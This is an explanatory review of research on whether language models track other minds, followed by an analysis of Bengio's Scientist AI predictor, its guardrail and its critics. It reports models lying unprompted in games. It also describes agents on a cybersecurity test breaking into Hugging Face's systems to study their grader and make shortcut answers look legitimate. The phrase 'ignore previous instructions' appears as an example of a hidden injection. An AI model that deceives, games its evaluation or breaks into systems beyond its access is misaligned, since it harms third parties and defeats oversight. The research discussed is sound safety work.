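P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(next word | t, text so far) × P(t | text so far),

where the sum runs over all types. The last factor is a posterior, like the one that a reader of kettle reviews computes.

Andreas demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements by one author. A third of the authors believed only list A, a third believed only list B, and the rest believed both, even where the lists contradicted each other. He trained a small network on the articles without telling it who wrote what. If the lists are equally long and have nothing in common, an author whose first five statements all come from list A has a 97% chance of believing only that list. The next statement then has a 98% chance of coming from list A, while a predictor that ignored authors would put the chance at 50%.

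The network learned to track which type of author was writing. After the fifth word of an article, a simple classifier could identify the type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. If each word stands for one statement, that is about the highest accuracy possible, because an author who believes both lists writes five statements from the same list one time in 16. When Andreas started the network in the average state for list-A articles, it wrote like a list-A author 89% of the time.

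Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit came to separate positive from negative reviews with 92% accuracy, though the network had never seen a rating. Holding that unit at an extreme value made the network write strongly positive or negative reviews. The unit's value would presumably have been high for both a delighted customer's review and a paid promoter's.

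These authors have beliefs and attitudes about the world, but training rewards a model for representing an author's beliefs about readers only under further conditions. A network could learn "promoters who admit a small flaw" as one more type of author, with no variable for what the promoters expect readers to think, as in the flat-rate account of the kettle reviews. Such a variable improves prediction only if the training text shows similar authors writing for readers with different suspicions and contains enough clues to tell those readers apart.

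Andreas claimed only that models sometimes infer approximate and partial versions of these states. He also pointed out that planning often requires a search of unlimited length, while a network does a fixed amount of computation for each word. A network can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps, as newer reasoning models do. If version (c) were right, and predicting an author took reasoning as capable as the author's own, a network that answered without these steps could not predict a good planner.

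### Three readings of a correct answer

Researchers usually test for these representations by asking a model what a character in a story believes. There are at least three ways to read a correct answer:

- The model may have used a shortcut, such as familiar wording or an easier question with the same answer. Its accuracy should then collapse when someone rewrites the story to remove the shortcut.
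- It may track who saw what, but only to a limited depth. It should then cope with new stories and get worse as the nesting deepens.
- It may have a general recursive procedure that it can apply to one more mind as reliably as to the last. Accuracy should then fall slowly with depth, and the ability should carry over from stories to games.

Shortcuts are not evidence for any version of the claim. Limited tracking supports version (b) for shallow nesting, and a general procedure would extend that support to deep nesting. Version (c) needs more evidence than either provides, because a model can keep track of what people know without being able to reason as well as they do.

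### Reading and changing a belief inside a model

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, examined the internal representations of Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They then added the statement that the pitcher contains almond milk. This is true in both versions, but Noor believes it only if she saw the swap.

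They recorded the activity of each attention head, a component that moves information between words, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on it. Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. For most heads, the probe predicted whether Noor believed the statement no better than chance, but for a group in the middle layers it was right more than 80% of the time. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar signals in a model that takes video as well as text.

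A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Zhu, Zhang and Wang also shifted the activations of the most informative attention heads while the model answered questions. Shifting them in the direction that represented "the character believes this, and it is false" raised accuracy on false-belief stories from 33% to 66%, while shifting them in a random direction had no effect.

Some of that gain may come from a greater tendency to contradict the facts, which would raise accuracy on false beliefs and lower it on true ones. Accuracy on true beliefs did fall, from 95% to 85%. A fairer measure is how often a model gets both the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story right. For Mistral this rose from 31% to 58%, a real improvement. For DeepSeek-7B it barely moved, from 37% to 38%, even though accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, so most of that model's gain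 was probably a change of bias.

### How a model finds out what Carla believes

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model gets from a story to an answer about a character's belief, mainly in Llama-3-70B, an open model from 2024. In one story of this format, Bob and Carla are working in a busy restaurant. Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer. Then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

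The model passes the text through 80 layers. Each word has a list of numbers attached to it, which every layer can read and add to.

1. In layers 20 to 34, the model marks the characters and objects by order of appearance. Bob and the bottle are each "first", and Carla and the cup are each "second".
2. In layers 33 to 38, the drinks carry copies of these marks. "Beer" has "first character, first object" attached to it, and "coffee" has "second character, second object". Each drink also has a mark for its own place in the order.
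3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their marks travel to the last word of the prompt. Attention heads compare them with the marks on earlier words, find the match at "coffee", and bring back the mark "second drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the last word uses "second drink" to look back again, and this time it fetches the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. The model carries a reference to a piece of information and retrieves the information itself only when needed. This suits a system that reads a story before it knows the question.

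The best evidence that the model represents the answer by its position before it represents the word itself comes from an experiment that copied activations between two stories. The second story had the characters in the opposite order and different drinks, and its correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. Researchers copied the activations at the last word of this story into the original one. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they did it between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original. A model that was already carrying the word "tea" would not have answered "beer".

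If the question is what Carla believes the bottle contains, no drink carries the pair of marks for Carla and the bottle, so the correct answer is "unknown". The answer changes if the story adds that Carla can observe Bob's actions. The model then marks that sentence too, and between layers 24 and 31 it looks back to the mark from later words and retrieves information that adds Bob's actions to what Carla knows. Prakash and colleagues think this information is Bob's place in the order of characters, but they could not be certain because the stories had only two characters.

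A shortcut based on wording would not easily explain this, since the marks record order and not particular names or drinks. It is also the kind of evidence version (b) needs, because changing a variable inside the predictor changes the prediction. But the researchers studied only first-order beliefs about a drink, in 80 very simple stories that the model got right. Most of the mechanism isn't specific to minds, either. The four steps would answer "what did Carla put in the cup?" just as well, and only the lookback to the sentence about who can see whom deals with knowledge.

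The result counts against version (c) for these stories, because the model looks up what Carla knows and never has to work out what she would conclude from it. Carla isn't trying to outwit anyone, though, so the result may not hold for strategic or deceptive text.

### How deep the tracking goes

You et al., whose audit found so few real fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer of belief depends on a different event. They tested four 2026 models on these questions, at first without allowing any written reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

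| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92 | 62 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33 | 42.5 | 16 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41 | 17 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60 | 49 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14 |

Even if a model handled every layer as reliably as the first, it would make more mistakes on deeper questions because errors compound. With 92% accuracy per layer, GPT-6 Sol would get about 72% of fourth-order questions right, more than twice its actual score. The other three models start so low that compounding alone would explain most of their decline. The small rises at fifth order may occur because the deepest belief usually goes back to an early event in the story, so a model that names an early location will sometimes be right.

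You et al. found that in two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, 75% and 50% of wrong fourth-order answers, respectively, were correct answers to a shallower question. For example, when asked where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is, a model might give the place where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is. The researchers then hid one paragraph of the story at a time. For most of these errors, the answer depended most on the paragraph that settled the shallower question. So the models retrieve evidence about beliefs but stop partway along the chain.

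When the four models could think at length before answering, their average accuracy rose from 20% to 61% at fourth order and from 22% to 58% at fifth. With this extra thinking, accuracy was only slightly lower at fifth order than at fourth, which is closer to what a general procedure would produce. The models seem to carry out the procedure more in their written steps than in a single pass through the network, as Andreas's remark about planning would suggest.

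This limits version (b), because all four models predict ordinary text very well, yet none can reliably follow four nested beliefs without working through them. Predicting ordinary text may never have required that ability. The people in You and colleagues' pilot, who could not reread the stories, answered only about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions correctly, and people who can't keep track of such beliefs probably don't write about them often.

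### Earlier tests and their critics

Much weaker models had earlier scored much higher. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026; preprint 2024) found in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* that GPT-4 matched adults overall on true-or-false questions about short stories and beat them at sixth order. But they count the person answering as one of the minds, so their sixth order corresponds to three or four nested mental states in the story. You and colleagues found that these sixth-order statements depended on only two distinct events on average. In about half of the true statements with three or more nested states, the story had stated the nested thought outright. The adults took the same test, so the comparison with GPT-4 is fair, but it mostly compares how well each could follow a complicated sentence.

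*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) reviews other early successes, including Michal Kosinski's finding that GPT-4 solved 75% of classic false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) had already shown that small changes to Kosinski's stories, such as making the bag of popcorn transparent, led an earlier model to give wrong answers. Keller and Eisenmann report the same weakness in second-order tasks. GPT-4 passed a standard test but not all the rewritten versions.

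A model may fail an altered story for reasons other than reliance on a shortcut. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the stories one step at a time and traced many errors to a poor grasp of transparency, which could lead to wrong answers even in a model that tracks beliefs properly.

High scores can also mislead. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Meta's LLaMA2 was better than people at recognising a faux pas, where the speaker doesn't know that a remark will hurt. When the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, LLaMA2's advantage proved illusory. It may simply have tended to assume that the speaker didn't know. These scores belong to models several generations old, but a test in which the same answer is nearly always right would inflate a new model's score just as much.

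### Playing against an opponent who adapts

In a repeated game, unlike in a test based on a story, the opponent reacts to the model, and the model has to use what it infers. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), language models and people played an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk. The employer, a program that adapted to the employee's behaviour over 150 rounds, chose whether to inspect.

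The researchers fitted four models to each group's choices. The first played a fixed random mixture, the second repeated choices that had been rewarded, and the third counted the employer's past moves. The fourth, called influence play, also accounted for how the employee's own choices would affect the employer's expectations. The researchers call influence play second-order because they count the player's own belief as one level, but in this report's terms "the employer expects me to shirk" is a first-order thought.

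Influence play fitted both GPT-5 and people best, though its margin over the random mixture was much smaller for people. GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model shirked in at least 95% of rounds and earned much less than people did. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its earnings rose to the human level and influence play became the best description of its choices. This is evidence for version (a), that the best compact explanation of behaviour contains nested agents, when the behaviour is a language model's. But influence play does not fully explain GPT-5's behaviour, because GPT-5 changed its choice in 53% of rounds and simulations of the fitted model did so in only 43%.

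In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 and people faced opponents that reasoned at three different depths. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three, and it scored better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people scored slightly worse. A model that estimates each player's depth from their choices placed GPT-5 one step above its opponent each time. People were clearly one step above only the simplest opponent. GPT-5's play looks more like a general procedure than any of the story test results do, although the opponents covered only three depths, and players who more often matched their depth to the opponent's did not score reliably higher.

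Estimates of depth are based on choices and can't show what produced those choices. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used a hide-and-seek game with two hiding places, in which the opponents were programs that updated explicit beliefs about the other player, so the researchers could read those beliefs exactly. When they gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's current belief, it made the best choice in 96% of 54 decisions, up from 67%. When it had to infer the belief from the history of play, its estimates were worse than answering "50%" every time.

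GPT-5.4 could also follow the opponent's recursive rules almost perfectly when given them in writing. So it has something like a general procedure for calculating with beliefs, but it struggles to find out what the beliefs are. Negotiators in Colored Trails faced the same problem when inferring goals from offers.

Xie and colleagues also found that a model can play better without knowing more about its opponent's mind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on examples of good moves. Playing the seeker against an opponent that modelled another player's learning, it went from losing an average of 13.5 points per match to winning 2.3. A version also trained to write out its predictions improved too, but its reports of the opponent's beliefs were still less accurate than making the same guess every time.

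Another version learned only to forecast the opponent's next move. Its squared error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for a constant guess of 50%. Training the model to write out the opponent's internal state as well gave worse forecasts, though the two versions differed in other ways. Forecasts were also worse when the model wasn't told what kind of opponent it faced, with an error of 0.052 instead of 0.012 on a new set of matches. A model can therefore predict a recursive opponent well without stating the opponent's beliefs, which fits poorly with version (c). This result fits version (b) only if the model represents those beliefs internally, which the researchers did not check.

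### Choosing the same word as a partner

Reasoning about other minds can also be cooperative. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, gave two copies of a model different professions and asked them to choose the same word from a list without communicating. Suppose one is a tailor, the other a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

If both know each other's profession, "stitches" is the sensible choice because it suits both. If the tailor knows that the partner is a surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, both should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of sewing and the tailor can work that out. If neither knows the other's profession, "bicycle" is the sensible choice because it is the only word that doesn't depend on a profession.

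Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded nearly every time in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models, nearly all of them small open ones, made the right choice together in only 20% to 30% of games where one player knew more than the other. The usual mistake was for the tailor to choose "fabric" or "stitches" as if the surgeon knew about the tailoring. When neither player knew anything, almost every model failed unless the prompt told it to consider what the partner knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled.

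Keeping one's own knowledge apart from a partner's is a first-order problem, so the small models' tracking is shallower than their scores on familiar stories suggest. Human senders in the marble game had some of the same trouble. Rocca and colleagues haven't yet tested people on the word game. The successes also call for some caution, since a model that plays with a copy of itself may agree with it because the two share the same tendencies. Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the word lists on which it did so well.

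### Lies that nobody asked for

Models that represent what others will do might use these representations to mislead them without being told to. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, tested eight models, all now outdated, in games with two options. The main game was matching pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. The model chose in secret, then sent the other player a message in its own words before that player chose. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as deceptive if it named the option the model had not chosen. The table shows how many times this happened in 144 games under four conditions.

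| Model | Matching pennies | Other player has already chosen | All payoffs are zero | Prompt adds that lying is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 32 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 25 | 32 | 58 |

The second column is the most informative. It covers games where the other player had already chosen, so a lie was useless, and the models told far fewer lies. This condition comes close to Ward and colleagues' test for intention, because it removes the lie's chance of having an effect and changes almost nothing else. Llama 3 70B is a partial exception. It made 32 false statements in games where nothing was at stake, so some of its lies in the other games were probably just inconsistencies between its message and its choice.

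The models weren't especially good at lying. As Crawford showed with the fake army, a message in a game of pure conflict should give the other side no information, so in this game about half of the messages should be false. Llama 3 70B came close, lying 49% of the time. Claude Opus lied in only 22% of games, so an opponent who believed everything it wrote would usually have won, unless many of its other messages were vague.

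Explaining these lies requires at most a first-order thought, "the other player will act on what I write". This is modest support for version (a) but little evidence about version (b), since networks can also learn to bluff from the results of negotiations. Taylor and Bergen think it unlikely that the models had seen this exact game in training, but they had certainly seen plenty of text about competition. On Andreas's account, a model given such a prompt infers what sort of player would be in the game and writes what that player would write, so the lie would come from the character the model is predicting.

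## The Scientist AI proposal: predicting manipulators without becoming one

A language model that lies in a game may be writing what a player of that game would write. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants a predictor, called Scientist AI, that can explain such a player without speaking as one, and he founded the non-profit LawZero to develop the idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI as a system that explains the world from observations instead of acting in it to imitate or please people. It would consist of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions.

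Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, worked out the mathematics for one component of the proposal, the Predictor. They trace the danger in current systems to goals that nobody specified. Training on human text plausibly teaches a model human drives along with human knowledge, and further training on people's ratings rewards answers for their effect on the rater. Fine-tuning experiments in which models take on a malicious character also raise this concern. The Predictor would instead learn to treat text as evidence to explain, and its training would not reward it for the effects of its answers.

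### Turning text into evidence

An ordinary language model learns to reproduce a sentence such as "the Earth is constantly accelerating upward". The developers of a Scientist AI would first rewrite it as "the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward", which is true even though the claim is false. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act and the rewriting contextualisation. They would also rewrite text that is neither true nor false, so "Hello!" would become a record that somebody said "Hello!" The developers would keep plain factual wording for direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) explains that even a claim in a scientific paper counts as a communication act.

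A second model, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain a record, and the Predictor gives each one a probability. Whenever somebody claims X, the Explainer must include the statement "X is true" among its proposals. Including this latent variable trains the Predictor to judge facts even in subjects where nearly all the data consist of what people said. It also lets a user ask whether X is true separately from what people would say about it.

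Training moves the Predictor, Q, towards a Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where y is the statement in question, x is its context, Dₙ is the set of n records and P₀ is a prior that favours theories with short descriptions. The training objective J(Q) is zero only when Q gives exactly the posterior's answers, and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates this posterior. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because its data or its prior may mislead it.

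The Predictor's answers can also change the world, as a price forecast can move a market. Developers may train the Predictor to forecast such effects, but they may not reward, penalise or select a version of it for the effects of its answers. This requirement, called consequence-invariance, rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and choosing between saved versions by how their forecasts turned out after release. Observations made after release may still enter a later dataset as ordinary records.

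A company could easily break this rule by accident. If it withdrew one version because customers disliked the answers and kept another that they liked, it would be manually selecting versions for the effects of their answers.

### The kettle review as a record

Suppose again that half of the promoters in the kettle example anticipate suspicion. The data would include the fact that a certain account posted, on a certain date, that the kettle works well and has a short cord. The Explainer must propose "the kettle works well" and "the cord is short". It may also propose "the reviewer is a paid promoter" and "the reviewer expects readers to distrust pure praise". With the same numbers as before, the Predictor should give a probability of 0.65 to an honest reviewer, 0.32 to a promoter who anticipates suspicion and 0.03 to a promoter who doesn't, so the kettle is again 69% likely to work.

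Every reviewer in the example praises the kettle, so the next review will almost certainly praise it too. A model trained only to continue reviews gets direct practice at predicting praise, but not at judging whether the kettle is good.

Now suppose that a laboratory tests the kettle and it fails. This result is a measurement, so it enters the data as a fact. A kettle that fails is seven times as likely to have a paid review behind it as an honest one, other things being equal, so the probability of an anticipating promoter rises from 0.32 to 0.72. The most probable explanation of the review is now a promoter who plans how to disarm suspicious readers. The calculation uses this model of a manipulator to lower the probability that the review is honest, and it has no goal of selling the kettle.

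The design doesn't guarantee that the explanation will include the promoter's beliefs. The Explainer has to address whether a claim is true, but not what its author wants readers to think. On a single site with stable habits, a prior that favours short descriptions will give more weight to the flat-rate account, which leaves the promoter's beliefs out.

### Containing a manipulator and being one

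Bengio and colleagues argue that the exact posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being one, because it has no objective over its own outputs. Its answers follow from the prior and the data by the rules of probability, and no step of the calculation selects an answer for its effects. Bengio compares such a predictor to the laws of physics, which have no preference about what happens. A perfect simulation of physics would include people plotting against each other, but it would not be trying to help any of them.

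Bengio and colleagues add that people could query the explanations. If a hidden manipulator were the best explanation of some data, someone who asked for the explanation should find the manipulator in it. An explanation that sounded good but didn't support its conclusion would contain inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises. This check covers only what the Predictor can put into words, and they concede that a network might hold beliefs it never puts into words.

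Finally, they argue that modelling a manipulator makes the system more cautious. A surrounding program uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it compares the predicted log-odds of a specified harm with and without the release, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. A posterior that gives substantial weight to a malicious agent also gives a high probability to the harm that agent would do, so the guardrail should withhold more answers.

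This works for a manipulator who lives in the world that the theory describes, as the kettle promoter does. It's less clear that it works when the theory says a manipulator is producing the data. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this possibility in 2016. A predictor might consider the theory that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting exactly the observations it has seen to win its trust, and will later insert well-timed errors to influence our world. A predictor that believed this theory would forecast whatever the beings chose to broadcast, which could include a low probability of harm just before the harm occurred, and modeling the beings better would not raise that probability.

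The defence must then be that the theory is too complicated to get much weight. Cohen and Hutter point out in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that the beings would have to pick our world from all those worth influencing. A theory that picks our world from the same set without any beings should be simpler. Bengio and colleagues likewise expect that, under a broad prior, few theories contain the coordinated machinery a harmful plan needs. These are informal judgements about which theories are simple, and the posterior depends on both.

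### A bound on dangerous networks

No computer can calculate the exact posterior over so many statements, so developers would train a neural network to approximate it. The remaining worry is that this network might contain some process that produces sensible explanations but also gives false assurances of safety, consistently enough to let a harmful plan through.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail switched on, raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit compared with releasing nothing. They sort all possible predictors into bands, so that the predictors in a band have nearly the same training loss. They then prove that at every step of training

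probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network is random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of a band. After training, the dangerous share of every band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the average over all the bands, which is the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were a thousand, that probability would be at most one in a billion. The theorem is useful only if both numbers are small, which it doesn't show.

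Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20000. They offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

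Without independence, the number could be enormously larger. A network that misjudges one message as safe because of its warm tone will probably misjudge many others for the same reason. If one predictor in a million misjudged all 10,000 messages, R_shell would be at least one in a million, however many messages the harm required. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge something close to this in an appendix, noting that their estimate of rarity can collapse if the harmful errors line up with ways in which predictors vary a lot with little increase in training loss.

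The case for a small C_bad is that training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so it does not select for harmful predictors. Bengio compares this to Go. If about one move in a hundred is good, a random player has a 10^-200 chance of playing 100 good moves in a row. But a program trained only to predict experts' moves, with no reward for winning, plays good moves far more than 1% of the time, because it learns to predict good moves. So training can favour behaviour that leads to an outcome without rewarding the outcome.

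The natural reply is that false assurances of safety, unlike good Go moves, are not in the training target. Training penalises them whenever it checks them, and Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety questions a minimum weight. This reply does not cover questions that training checks poorly.

The Scientist AI proposal acknowledges that nobody can compute C_bad or R_shell directly. It suggests training many networks and searching narrow bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

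### What the argument takes for granted

The table shows how much of the case Bengio and colleagues have proved.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if C_bad exists |
| C_bad and R_shell are small | Argued informally |
| The network approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
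| "X is true" keeps its ordinary meaning inside the network | Assumed, with suggested tests |
| The posterior recognises the relevant hazards | Assumed |
| Nobody chose the data or the prior in order to cause harm | Assumed |
| The Predictor is safe against misuse and hostile queries, or alongside other Predictors | Out of scope |

The assumption about hazards matters because the definition of danger uses the posterior's own estimate of harm. If nothing in the data suggests that a chemical is toxic, a predictor that helps spread it does not count as dangerous under the definition.

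The guardrail also checks one answer at a time, but harm can build up over many. Suppose 100 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05, which is below the threshold, and the increases add up. Together they multiply the odds by about 148, so a chance of one in a million becomes about one in 6,700. Bengio and colleagues say that a real deployment would need a budget for the total risk, and leave the details to future work.

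The 2026 paper reports no experiments and gives requirements for contextualisation but no algorithm. Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor from scratch, so their proposal also depends on it becoming as capable as existing language models. They argue that this is possible because contextualised data lose none of the original information, but they have not tested it. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, also present Scientist AI as a set of design requirements, which they combine with monitoring, independent checks and limits on what an AI system can access.

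When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named the meaning of the latent variables, which could drift. For example, "the kettle works" might come to mean "a careful reader of the reviews would conclude that the kettle works". The two usually agree, but they differ when a promoter is good enough to fool careful readers, which is when an honest answer matters most.

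In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about this kind of drift. A training method cannot guarantee an honest system if it relies only on feedback about behaviour and does not favour one equally capable system over another. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. It may learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would say. Both fit all the training data, and they differ only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems like Scientist AI. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both 2026 papers, so they are not wholly independent critics.

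The theorem rules out certainty of honesty, but not a high probability of it. Bengio and colleagues would also deny that their training is indifferent between honest and distorted meanings, because a distorted meaning needs a longer description and has to stay consistent with paraphrases, measurements and contradictory claims from many sources. Whether the honest meaning is the simplest one for a network to learn is an empirical question. They propose to study it by asking about the same claim in both kinds of wording and checking whether the answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation.

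Bengio accepts that the design only partly solves the problem. The Predictor might return "unknown" for a question it could have worked out, but with enough data and computation it should not be confidently wrong. That may be enough for a guardrail, which can refuse whenever the Predictor is uncertain.

### A planner inside the predictor

Suppose the Predictor has to forecast what a skilled negotiator will write. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued that a system able to simulate a person's means-end reasoning (working out which actions will achieve a goal) must itself contain that ability. Cohen and Hutter describe a worrying scenario that could follow, in which the planner inside the system discovers that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over people, and then gains it.

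Yudkowsky has also argued that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Somebody who writes "10403 = 101 × 103" may have started with the two primes and multiplied them, but a predictor that has seen only "10403 =" has to factor the number. An author may also spend days on a paragraph that a predictor has to anticipate word by word. A predictor may therefore need to be more intelligent than the author, and training on human text doesn't limit it to human ability.

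This is what perfect prediction would take. A network with limited capacity can spread its probability over many possible factors, which adds very little to its loss because such lists are rare. Learning how promoters usually write improves its predictions more. But the Scientist AI design aims at the exact posterior, and with enough computation the Predictor should factor the number. If version (c) is right, and predicting a skilled author takes reasoning as capable as the author's, a successful Predictor will contain that reasoning. Its safety therefore can't depend on its being less capable than the manipulators it models.

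Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner does nothing by itself. It takes a goal, a set of available actions and an account of how those actions affect the world, and returns a plan. If it plans how to manufacture computers using keystrokes that send emails and access a bank account, no computers get made unless something sends the emails. When a system simulates a human planner, the plan is a set of values in the computer's memory, which the rest of the system uses to predict what the human would do.

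Those values could directly carry out a harmful plan only if the planner's task were to choose what to write in that memory to affect the world. Simulating a person never gives the planner that task. A simulated kettle promoter wants to sell kettles and plans to post a review, but the planned review only changes a probability inside the Predictor.

A predictor might do some planning of its own, beyond the planning it simulates. A good predictor has to choose what to compute next, and in 2008 Yudkowsky suggested that whatever makes these choices would have its own goal of accurate prediction and might seek power to achieve it. The reply about missing inputs doesn't work here, because this part of the system has a goal and its choices change the computation.

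Cohen and Hutter argue instead that, in the system's experience, its choices have only ever affected the computation. The simplest theory of its situation includes only those effects, so the system has no reason to look for ways to influence anything outside. This argument is strongest while the system has no experience of affecting the world. A predictor that learned from the results of its published forecasts would gain that experience, so Scientist AI's ban on such feedback helps here too.

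### When the modelled minds exceed human ability

Cohen and Hutter defend systems that imitate people partly by pointing to human limits. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation. They also argue that human planning is good but a little lazy, and that a human's story about a superintelligence contains no workable plan for taking over the world, because its author doesn't have one.

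This protection disappears when the text comes from something more capable than human authors. AI agents already produce a great deal of strategic text. Lu and Bengio describe an incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026, in which agents taking a cybersecurity test reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They had found a shortcut to the answers, but expected the automated grader to check their activity records and reject their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked and to make their results look legitimate.

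In fact, the grader checked only whether the answers were correct. A good explanation of those messages would have to include the agents' false belief about the grader. A system that learned to imitate the agents would no longer be copying a person.

The argument that a plan needs a way to affect the world applies however capable the planner is, but an imitator provides that way by writing whatever its simulated author would write. If that author is a superhuman manipulator, the reader gets the manipulator's messages.

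Scientist AI has fewer ways to output manipulative text because it answers with probabilities, but it still can. Bengio and colleagues point out that their Predictor could reproduce ordinary next-word prediction if asked for the probability of each possible next word. A program that asked for these probabilities word by word for a manipulator's next message would produce the message. Manipulative text could also reach people through the written explanations, which they are meant to read. If the model includes superhuman minds, much more depends on which questions the surrounding program may ask and on whether the guardrail recognises a manipulative answer.

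### Steering, misuse and forecasts that change the outcome

The design addresses the danger that a modelled agent might steer the Predictor's outputs. The argument that it succeeds is strongest for the exact posterior and weaker for the trained network. Even if no modelled agent ever influenced an answer, a user could still ask what message would manipulate someone, and publishing a prediction could still change the outcome it predicts.

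A seller could ask the Predictor how likely a suspicious reader is to buy the kettle after seeing each of 100 draft reviews, then post the draft with the highest probability. The Predictor would be honest throughout, and the more accurate it was, the better the manipulation would work. The seller would do the planning, outside the Predictor, by choosing among the drafts. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't cover misuse by people. The guarantees also don't prevent anyone from building the Predictor into an agent.

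The guardrail could refuse the seller if its designers had listed this kind of manipulation as a harm. If they had listed only large disasters, it would let the answers through, because one more misleading kettle review would hardly change the probability of a disaster. Contextualisation gives some protection against a different abuse, hidden instructions in documents. If a document contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the Predictor receives a record that somebody wrote them, which it has no reason to obey.

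A forecast can change the outcome it predicts even if the forecaster has no bad intentions. Suppose every promoter is simple, and a review site publishes a 0.91 probability that a review admitting a flaw is honest. Promoters read this and learn that admitting a flaw earns trust. If the share of promoters who adopt the trick equals the published probability, 91% of them will adopt it, and only 52% of the reviews that admit a flaw will be honest. If the site publishes 0.61 instead, 61% of promoters adopt the trick and the forecast is correct.

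Bengio and colleagues build this into the design. The Predictor treats publication as an intervention in the world, and the surrounding program looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, the system publishes q for y).

Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the AI instead predict what would happen in a world where it does not exist or has no influence. This removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions, but on the review site its prediction would be 0.91, which would stop being accurate once people read it.

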